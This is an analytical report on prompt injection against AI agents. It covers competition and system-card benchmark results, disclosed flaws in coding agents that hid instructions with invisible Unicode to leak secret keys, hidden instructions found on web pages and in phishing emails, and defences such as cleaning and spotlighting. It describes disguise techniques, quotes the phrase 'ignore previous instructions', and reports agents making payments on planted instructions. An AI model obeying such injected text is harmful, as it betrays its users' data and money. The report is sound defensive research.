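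Imitated reasoning ranked first, but ten of the 13 models ran with thinking turned off, so they had no extended reasoning trace to confuse with the attacker's text. Dziemian and colleagues say it's unclear whether the strategy would work as well with thinking turned on. When they tried a selection of successful attacks on every model, imitated reasoning succeeded 27% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the three best strategies. They suggest that different models may use different formats for reasoning.

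The most widely reusable attack in the competition presented the conversation as a simulation. With minimal changes, the same template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### A competition without filters

Dziemian and colleagues wanted to measure the models themselves, so they asked companies that place filters in front of their models by default to switch those filters off. That was reasonable, but it means the competition can't show how much disguising an instruction helps it get past a filter. Also, no one reviewed the source text before the agent read it.

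Two of the five conditions for a disguised attack therefore held automatically, and encoding an instruction only added the risk that the model would fail to decode it. Encoded and hidden text still did about as well as average, at 3.4% against 3.2% overall, although that reasoning would suggest it should have done worse.

The models may have decoded most of the text without trouble, or the participants may have encoded only part of each attack and relied on something else to persuade the model. Encoding might also have helped against the models' own training, if that training mainly covers plainly written attacks. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations. Reverse CAPTCHA, the test in which models rarely acted on invisible text without hints, doesn't either, because it measured compliance with harmless instructions.

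A proper comparison would write each instruction both plainly and in disguise, then run both versions on the same agents with and without a filter. Yu and colleagues came close to this design with their defence inside one small model, where encoding went from a disadvantage to an advantage once the defence was on. I wouldn't assume that the competition's ranking of strategies would stay the same if a filter were added.

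### The newest models

Gray Swan has since turned its competitions into a benchmark, which Anthropic uses in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The version in that card has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Participants had developed these attacks against other models, and they had worked on several of them. The attacks are meant to cause serious and irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making unwanted payments.

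| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model did best, but the test conditions didn't obviously favour its models. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their public interfaces, which may include some.

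The next card, for Claude Fable 5.1, uses a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the risk for Fable 5.1 was in operating a computer, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

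On the enlarged set, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time after one attempt and 4.8% after 15, up from 0.2% and 2.0%. The new attacks are the obvious explanation, but Anthropic also now runs the test with classifiers that route some requests about cybersecurity or biology to the older Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, this happened in 23% of runs and made no visible difference. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

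Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card by Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the card again has a section on prompt injection.

OpenAI and Google publish fewer comparable results. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injections and 99.99% for resisting direct ones. If those scores are shares of attacks resisted, about 2.9% of indirect attacks got through. That is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on the Gray Swan attacks, but the tests differ, so the two figures don't show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

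VentureBeat examined earlier cards from both companies. The GPT-5.2 card gave scores on injection tests but didn't break them down by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's Gemini 3 card described greater resistance than earlier models had, but didn't give absolute success rates by type of agent.

### What happens after fifteen attempts

Anthropic's figures for one attempt and for 15 make it possible to check the assumption behind the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. For Opus 5, the chance *p* per attempt is 0.2% and the number of attempts *k* is 15:

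1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The measured rate was 2.0%. The same calculation is possible for two other models in that card:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, predicted | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding could account for most of the gap for Opus 5. A published figure of 0.2% might be 0.15% rounded up, which would make the prediction 2.2%. Rounding can't account for the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the prediction is nearly twice the measured rate.

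The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attacker succeeds 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 27, the average success rate is 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts, the chance of success is 58% in the weak scenario and still zero in the others, for an average of 2.1%. Extra attempts may also help less because similar attacks fail for the same reason.

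This example is invented, but another of Anthropic's tests closely resembles it. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer. With thinking on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the formula predicts that about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

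An average success rate may therefore describe hardly anyone's actual risk. In that test, the chance of success per attempt was about 7.5% in one scenario, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. The formula exaggerates how fast the average risk grows, but a user whose work resembles the weak scenario still faces an above-average risk, and an attacker who finds a weak scenario can concentrate on it.

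### Why fixed attacks make models look safer

A fixed set of attacks usually consists of ones developed against older or weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them on every model. Of these, 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5. The attacks from Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A collection made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore overstate a strong model's robustness.

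Gray Swan reduces this problem by selecting attacks that worked on several models, but nobody developed them against the new model, as a determined attacker would. Models that took part in a competition are at a disadvantage because some of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore treated Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not comparable in the Opus 5 card, and the Fable 5.1 card leaves out every model that the participants had attacked.

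Fable 5.1's results differed widely between the two kinds of test. In the coding scenarios of the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. Anthropic also tested coding with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade succeeded 9.26% of the time with a single attempt. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Neither test included Anthropic's filters for injected instructions.

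Some of those successful attacks may have been against Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier intervenes. But Shade's success rate against Opus 4.8 was 7.03% in the previous card, so the switch to Opus 4.8 can't account for all of the 9.26% unless the attacker had also improved.

The models' ranking also changes between benchmarks, so a buyer who compared them on only one could easily pick the wrong model. Fable 5.1 has the best result on the fixed attacks, but Opus 5 (2.68%) and Sonnet 5 (0.3%) did much better against Shade. In the Opus 5 card, Mythos 5 beat Sonnet 5 on the fixed attacks, with 2.6% against 5.9%. But in the same card's browser-agent tests, attacks by professional testers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

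The Fable 5.1 card also corrects an error in earlier comparisons of thinking and no thinking. Gray Swan found that, in its tests for previous cards, Claude 5 models had been able to think even in runs labelled as thinking off. So the Opus 5 card's coding results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which differ by a few hundredths or tenths of a percentage point, don't measure the effect of thinking. In the corrected coding test, the effect still goes in both directions. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded less often with thinking (2.68%) than without (3.61%), while attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded more often with thinking (0.3%) than without (0.15%).

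*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) uses a language model to write a new attack for every run instead of relying on fixed attacks. The model gets feedback from a judge and may try up to five times. The agents work with services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and the attacks exploit whatever the user has left unclear. For instance, if a user asks an agent to email a summary to a customer's account manager, a planted note may supply a different address. Across 215 scenarios and eight models, attack success rates ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Two other types of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, because the user had set an explicit limit, such as changing only one field.

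These rates are high partly by design. Dingeto and Leeney selected scenarios with the help of a weaker model and counted partial successes, so they call their absolute figures an upper bound. They also found that retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed attack, and that adapting the attack to feedback added another 8.3. The second figure comes from 96 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of −4 to +21, so the benefit of adapting is less certain than the benefit of retrying.

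PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if its claim is right, a result of zero successful attacks on another benchmark reflects the limits of that benchmark's attacks as well as the strength of the model.

Adaptive tests can overestimate the risk. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is later tested in and makes 200 attempts in each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they're attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. The risk to a given user is probably between the results of the two kinds of test, but neither shows where.

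Fixed attacks are especially poor at measuring how well models resist disguised instructions. If a disguise works because neither the filter nor the model has seen it before, it loses much of its value once it is published and developers can train against it. A low score then shows only that a model can handle disguises that have already been published. The system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 don't report disguised and plain attacks separately, so their low rates could mean that the models resist disguised instructions or that the tests contained few of them.

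## What has happened outside the laboratory

Benchmarks count attacks that researchers staged or invited. Outside them, researchers have reported flaws that vendors then fixed, and security teams have found hostile instructions on live websites and in real email. Prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims by May 2026, according to *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), a post by the security company Darktrace.

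A disclosed flaw proves that an attack could have worked on a product people were using. People who find an instruction on a web page usually can't see which agents read the page or what those agents did afterwards, so they can prove only that somebody wrote it.

### Flaws that researchers found and vendors fixed

Two disclosures from the summer of 2025 involved invisible characters in coding agents. One concerned Amazon Q Developer, an extension for the VS Code editor that had over a million downloads at the time. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* showed that the extension didn't remove invisible characters from the files it read, so a file that looked harmless to a developer could contain instructions for the agent. The blog had already shown that an injection in the same product could steal sensitive information or run an attacker's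 code, which put the developer's whole computer at risk.

The blogger reported the problem to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on July 5, 2025, using an email address from the project's GitHub page. AWS asked for a submission through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but took several more days to add its AI products to the products covered there. It declared the flaw resolved by August 8 and said it would issue neither a public advisory nor a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a known vulnerability. Companies that rely on such catalogues to decide what to update would not have learned of the flaw.

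The invisible text hid the instruction from the developer but made the attack less reliable than a plain-text version, because the latest Claude models sometimes refused to follow the instruction. This fits the Reverse CAPTCHA test, where compliance was low without hints.

Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes a demonstration in which invisible text led the agent to find a secret key on the developer's machine and send it to an outside site. The blogger told Sourcegraph on June 14, 2025, and the company fixed the flaw quickly, apparently just by cleaning the input. Neither post mentions anyone else exploiting these flaws.

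The blogger had warned the major model companies about invisible characters, in most cases at least 16 months earlier. As far as the blogger knew, only OpenAI had dealt with them before they reached its models, and Anthropic didn't intend to. Developers who built on another company's model therefore had to know about the problem and handle it themselves.

On May 1, 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to research by the company Pillar Security on a "Rules File Backdoor". The warning helps a person who views the file on GitHub's website, but not an agent that downloads the file directly.

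Email agents have had similar flaws. Darktrace describes ShadowLeak, a weakness in ChatGPT that researchers identified in September 2025 and OpenAI has since fixed. An attacker could send someone an email with a hidden prompt, and a ChatGPT agent connected to the mailbox would leak confidential information.

The Amazon Q and Amp demonstrations showed that all five conditions for a disguised attack can hold at once in a real product, which few benchmarks can establish.

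### What people hide on web pages

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, for phrases typical of prompt injections. It used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as one telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others promoted a business, asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries, or told agents to stay away. One site lured agents to a page that loaded text endlessly.

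Only a small number tried to steal data, and the example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Google also found commands to delete the user's files, but thought they were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

The number of pages in Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

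The collection that Khodayari and colleagues assembled is much the same. The most common template, used in 3,504 of the 15,387 injections, is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 13 injections were attempts to extract information, nine targeting the system prompt and four targeting secrets. The researchers found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl, or about eight in a million.

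Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a much more elaborate page in December 2025. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated comments, and contained hidden instructions telling any AI that reviewed advertisements to approve it. The page contained 24 attempts to do this, using page styling, invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, encodings and several languages. Whoever wrote the page had labelled the methods in its code. Unit 42 points out that only one of the attempts has to get past a security tool, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use.

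Two other security companies published their own finds. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, described ten live pages for Forcepoint. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, described two scams and tested them on AI agents. These are some of the more serious attempts from the three companies:

| Page | How the author hid the instruction | What it asked an AI to do | Evidence of success |
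|---|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement (Unit 42) | 24 attempts using many disguises | Approve the advertisement | No confirmed case |
| Payment request (Unit 42, Sewani) | A part of the page that browsers don't display | Send $5,000 through PayPal | None reported |
| Fake betting site (Unit 42) | In plain view, in the footer | Recommend it as the only trusted site | None reported |
| Page with a deletion command (Sewani) | In plain view | Delete files, apparently backups | None reported |
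| Fake software documentation (Zscaler) | Off-screen text and metadata | Pay $3 for a licence | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |
| Fake cryptocurrency site (Zscaler) | Page styling | Treat the site as the official one | 2 of 26 models misjudged it in some tests |

Nine of Sewani's ten pages hid their instructions with markup or page styling, and none used encoding. Several read like jokes or exercises. One has an instruction to write a poem about corn, another to include the word "cows" in every summary, and a third has a comment labelled "AI funnies". The page with a request for a secret key also has an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what players try to find in hacking competitions. Sewani nevertheless concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the only evidence is the pages, with no record of an agent acting on any of them.

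The payment scam Zscaler reported was clearly aimed at making money. It posed as documentation for a Python library and claimed that a developer needed a $3 key to fix an error. The same operator had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites. Zscaler gave a test agent tools for browsing and payment, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. The agent made the payment when running on Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

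Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the test used no real money. The test also doesn't show that hiding the text helped, because there was no version with the same text in plain view, and the visible page also asked human developers to pay. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the scam requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Card payments would be even harder for an outsider to trace, and a deceived agent's purchase of a $3 licence looks like any other customer's purchase to the card company.

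The cryptocurrency scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking investments. No model in Zscaler's tests accepted the fake when also given the official DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources but without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

### How common disguised wording is

In Unit 42's data, persuasion, such as false claims of authority, accounted for 85.2% of the methods used to get past a model's safeguards, compared with 2.1% for instructions in several languages and 1.8% for instructions split into pieces. The ad-review page was unusual in using encodings and invisible characters.

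It is less clear how often authors hide instructions from visitors. Unit 42 classed 37.8% as visible plain text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that about 13% were visible in their collection. Just over half of the injections in that collection were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Leaving those out doesn't close the gap, because about 96% of the remaining injections whose visibility they could check were hidden. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages its percentages cover, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

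The companies' counts also overlap, so adding them would count some pages twice. The page requesting $5,000 is in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, and a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

### Hidden text in email

Email lets an attacker choose who receives the instruction instead of waiting for an agent to visit a page. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

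The email security company Barracuda reported a more developed campaign on October 7, 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. Opening its password-protected attachment would lead to malware or stolen credentials. If the recipient overlooked the email, a hidden instruction could make their AI assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda lists HTML comments, page styling, encoding and invisible characters as common ways to hide such instructions. It didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't mention any assistant that followed the instruction.

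A successful attack of this kind would be hard to recognise, because the assistant only recommends the email and the person still has to open the attachment. Someone investigating the theft would find an ordinary phishing email and might never look at what the assistant had written about it.

Invoice fraud could work in a similar way. Barracuda describes an invoice whose hidden text told an AI to include in its summary a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. On October 26, 2026, another email security company reported an invoice fraud campaign that included a prompt injection aimed at email agents. The announcement, listed among the news items in Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, mentions no losses.

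Other attackers try to fool the security scanner instead of the user's assistant, as in the fake Booking.com invoice that SC Media described. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) report a phishing campaign of this type aimed at stealing login details. They write that attempts to make security tools classify a message as harmless account for almost all the prompt injection Sublime has seen in real email.

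The attacker's purpose isn't always clear. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email with hidden text that closely resembled instructions to an AI. The researcher who found it thought the text was probably a prompt injection but couldn't rule out meaningless filler or a false trail.

Sublime also uses the term "prompt injection" broadly, to include hidden text that contains no instruction. One phishing email about cloud storage hid the small print from an Adidas newsletter, and another, disguised as a health insurance notice, hid a passage from a romance novel. The attackers hoped that enough ordinary text would make a filter rate the whole message as harmless. Sublime caught both. Bertiger and Wescott, who work there, say that the injections that make headlines, which try to make an AI do something forbidden, are under 1% of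 what they see.

Wescott found a few dozen distinct cases of the filler technique in a single week but told IT Brew that "we did not see it work". This is useful evidence because Wescott's company sells protection against the technique and so has little reason to play down the threat. However, a filter's maker is least likely to have studied the emails that the filter missed.

The filler technique can inflate incident counts if emails that use it are counted as prompt injections. In July 2026, Barracuda identified over one million phishing emails that used it, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). These emails contained no instructions for any AI, but they have an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), with an AI-written summary.

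### More than a million matches in a day

MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* explains that attackers also use invisible characters to hide malicious code, so these characters can mislead a count in the same way. In September 2026, Microsoft described a case in which the characters produced a very large false signal.

Microsoft had built a search for hidden AI instructions in email, based on a group of invisible characters that injection research had made well known. The first version kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji include the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and researchers testing or forwarding messages.

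On February 8, 2026, the search matched roughly 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on February 26 the count reached 2.37 million. Based on the numbers alone, this looked like the start of a large injection campaign.

Microsoft's researchers then read a sample of the messages and found no instructions for an AI. The senders had inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for the exact word could miss it, and a machine-learning filter might split it into unfamiliar pieces. The senders wanted people to read the message and software to misread it, which is the reverse of how a hidden instruction works.

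The emails offered business loans and credit lines. They were part of a phishing campaign that the security company Fortra had documented before the senders started using these characters. On February 9 the emails came from 148 domains with names made from a small set of financial words. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, and almost stopped sending at weekends. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and after May 15 the senders largely abandoned the characters but continued the campaign.

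The disguise probably didn't help much against Microsoft's filters. Over 99% of the 1.3 million messages triggered protections that didn't depend on detecting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, the links and the wording. That leaves up to 13,000 messages that didn't, and Microsoft doesn't report how many reached an inbox. ActiveCampaign says its moderation gives the same verdict with or without the characters. If so, the disguise didn't help there either, but the moderation still failed to stop millions of the emails from being sent.

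Microsoft also doesn't give its sample size, so the other messages could have included a few real injections. The sender domains make a large number unlikely, since the loan campaign accounted for about 96% of the matches and most of the rest came from security products and mailbox providers.

### What counts of attempts can show

Researchers need to read the matched text, because many matches turn out not to be injections. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only about half of their 31,206 initial matches as injections. Google found that most of its initial matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles explaining the attack.

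The total also depends on what researchers count. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 1,463 injections asking for a story came from just two hosts, so counting injections makes the practice look far more widespread than counting hosts does. Many injections are also old. About 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Repeated scans therefore find many of the same instructions again, and we can't tell from the size of a collection how many attacks are new.

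Counts can also be too low, and disguised instructions are the most likely to be missed. Sewani searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", Google searched for similar ones, and Khodayari and colleagues used a list of 3,963. An instruction won't match if it is encoded or in a language the list doesn't cover, so disguised wording may seem rare on the web partly because of how people searched for it. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound for this reason. They add that a site could show an instruction only to AI agents and serve a page without it to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

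Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler sell protection against the attacks they describe in these reports, which may explain why Sewani and Zscaler claim more than their evidence supports. Google has mixed interests, because it sells security services but also wants people to trust AI that browses the web. I give more weight to statements that go against a company's interest, such as Sublime's remark that the headline attacks are rare.

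### Why confirmed harm is hard to find

Google, Unit 42, Sewani and Zscaler don't identify anyone who lost money or data because an agent obeyed a hidden instruction. But they study web pages, and evidence of harm would mostly be in the records of the people and businesses that use the agents.

A successful attack may also go unnoticed, because someone who reads only an email summary has no obvious way to tell that a stranger influenced it. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested a hidden instruction on an unprotected email summariser, using success criteria set in advance. The instruction worked every time, but the result doesn't apply to a product with filters or a better-defended design.

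The scarcity of known victims is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. If agents were regularly sending $5,000 to strangers, account holders would notice and complain, even if they didn't know the cause. People might never notice a biased summary, a slightly better ranking for a job applicant or a leaked document.

Some of the clearest documented consequences have been for the people who hid the instructions, such as the plaintiff in the United States who lost his electronic filing privileges. The judge could act because the hidden text was in a document that the court already had. To confirm that an agent caused harm, an investigator would also need records of the exact text that reached the model and the actions that followed. Those records belong to the victim and the company that runs the agent, and both may prefer not to publish them.

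## Cleaning, marking and screening incoming text

A developer can clean incoming text, mark it as untrusted and run a detector over it before it reaches an agent. These defences all work on the text itself, so obfuscation might defeat any of them. Researchers have also begun to look for signs of an injection inside the model, where the original wording may matter less.

### Why cleaning has to come before checking

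The rule that input should be decoded before it is checked is older than language models. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order* defines a software flaw in which a program checks its input before converting it to a standard form, so the check misses anything that becomes dangerous during the conversion. According to GCVE's *CWE-180*, the standard remedy is to decode and standardise the input before checking it, and never to decode the same input twice.

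Normalising an agent's input can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a sender puts invisible characters inside the words of a known attack phrase. A filter that searches the raw text for such phrases may miss it. If the application then removes the invisible characters before passing the text to the model, the model receives the restored phrase without any further check.

If the application cleans only the filter's copy, the filter may approve a harmless text while the model receives the original with a hidden instruction. The filter and the model therefore need the same cleaned version. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) adds that both should tokenize unusual characters the same way. It also recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text and logging what the cleaner removed, because the difference may be the best evidence of an attack.

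The old remedy of checking text after the last decoding step is harder to apply with language models, because that step may happen inside the model. An ordinary program decodes only what its programmer specified, but a model may decode a string that the cleaner left unchanged.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner meant to protect agents that make payments. The scanner recognised instructions containing lookalike letters or zero-width characters, and instructions in six languages other than English. It missed some encoded instructions, which it could have caught only if another program had decoded them first. The paper didn't test text encoded several times over, but suggests decoding such text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning the result each time.

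### Flags and Persian verbs

Many invisible characters have legitimate uses, so a filter shouldn't simply delete them all. When Microsoft searched email for hidden instructions, its search mistakenly matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. Software stores the Welsh flag as a plain flag followed by invisible characters that spell a code for Wales, with one more to mark the end. The same group of characters can spell a hidden sentence, so their presence alone doesn't show that a message is an attack. A good rule has to recognise the complete flag sequence and exempt only that sequence, not the rest of the message.

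With the flags excluded, these characters are so rare in ordinary mail that Microsoft treats them as a strong warning sign. It recommends removing them before matching keywords and before an AI assistant reads the email. If a cleaner removes them without first recording that they were present, the warning is lost.

Zero-width characters are harder to handle because people often use them in ordinary text. UnicodeFYI's *zero width character* explains that the zero-width joiner combines simple emoji into more complex ones, such as a white flag and a rainbow into a rainbow flag. The joiner also controls how groups of consonants appear in Indic scripts. The zero-width non-joiner keeps neighbouring letters in a Persian word from connecting, as in the verb for "I go". LibreOffice also lists Arabic, Malay, Hebrew, Nepali and Bengali among the languages that use these characters.

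Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, recommends cleaning text before it reaches the model, but warns that deleting all zero-width characters would break Indic text and emoji. A practical filter would look for the patterns that hidden messages produce. The open-source gateway for AI assistants described in *enclawed* (2026) nevertheless removes all zero-width characters, including joiners. This spoils a few emoji for a user who reads only English, but it introduces spelling errors into a Persian speaker's ordinary mail, and an agent that edits a document could save those errors in the user's file.

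Lookalike letters need to be replaced rather than deleted, and a longer list of replacements can cause more errors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) studied this with detectors of AI-written text, which the same characters can confuse. Zero-width characters made one detector wrongly label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. A hand-picked table of 47 lookalike pairs replaced 61.8% of the attackers' letters and altered 3% of undisguised documents in one collection. Unicode's full list replaced 98.0% of the letters, but it altered 15% of undisguised documents and made four of the nine detectors wrongly label more human-written texts as AI-written.

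There is less direct evidence on injections. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social media and similar pages, found that cleaning the HTML and Unicode text made models follow injected instructions less often. It also warns that cleaning may remove material the model needs.

### Reading the message as a picture

Microsoft's email filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text using optical character recognition. A word split by invisible characters looks normal in the picture, so the filter extracts the same word the recipient sees.

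Screening text extracted from a picture of the message works well against phishing, which targets the person looking at it. An injection targets the model, so the protection depends on which version the model receives. If the agent gets only the extracted text, it doesn't receive hidden text, just as an agent working from screenshots wouldn't, and nobody has to maintain a list of invisible characters. If only the filter uses the picture and the agent gets the original, the filter approves the visible text and the hidden instruction still reaches the model.

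Comparing the two versions would reveal hidden text, but so much hidden text is harmless that a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Text recognition also makes mistakes and loses information such as the addresses behind links. It doesn't remove instructions that are visible on the page, whether they are written in French, encoded or phrased as a plausible request.

### Marking text as untrusted

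Cleaning doesn't remove a plainly worded instruction. Marking leaves the instruction in place but tells the model that it came from an outsider. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three ways to do this while working at Microsoft:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking puts a marker between the words throughout the text.
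- Encoding converts the whole text into a standard encoding, such as Base64.

In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Attackers use encoding to hide instructions, but defenders can also use it to make a document look nothing like a request from the user.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply only with a particular keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time. Delimiting cut this roughly in half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

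Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding had little effect on most of GPT-4's scores but badly hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made mistakes when decoding. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. These models are also the most likely to understand an attacker's encoded instructions.

Weaker models have had trouble with milder marking too. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, spotlighting cut one automated attack's success rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash from 97.6% to 3%, but the model gave an empty reply 67.8% of the time. The more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro almost always replied, and the attack succeeded against it 33.4% of the time. Some of Flash's apparent resistance was therefore a failure to answer, though empty replies didn't noticeably increase on harmless email. The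 markers also roughly doubled the untrusted text's token count.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a similar result from a public competition to attack an email assistant. Hardly any attacks worked against Phi-3, a small model, when spotlighting was combined with long inputs. The researchers suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the complicated formatting.

Spotlighting also worked better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. The Gemini researchers used three automated methods to develop attacks on Gemini 2.0. Attacks developed without spotlighting succeeded 18.0%, 13.0% and 75.2% of the time when tested against it. When the methods could adapt to spotlighting, the rates rose to 82.4%, 64.8% and 82.2%. With a warning placed after the untrusted text instead, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 10.8% of the time. But the warning told the model not to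 reveal private information, which users sometimes want an agent to share.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same gap. Spotlighting and similar defences limited some of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to a 1% success rate, but human testers then found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

Hines and colleagues had expected attackers to imitate the markers, and suggested choosing new ones at random for each request. They compared the problem to old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so hobbyists could make free calls by imitating the tones. Random markers are harder to imitate, but they only work if the model doesn't obey instructions in the marked text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible marking, some possible model would react to the marked text exactly as it would to the original. A model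 that never obeys marked text would be safe, but that behavior depends on its training, and marking can't guarantee it.

Users don't always want the agent to refuse every marked instruction. In *CounterSteer* (2026), the banking tasks were the hardest for every defence. Attacks on the open model gpt-oss succeeded 85.0% of the time without a defence, 69.4% with spotlighting, and 45.8% and 37.5% with two injection classifiers. These tasks ask the agent to make payments based on a document, such as a bill, so an attacker can change the payment details without writing anything that looks like a command.

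Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting as one of several layers of defense, alongside detection tools, and has added it to Prompt Shields, its product for detecting injections.

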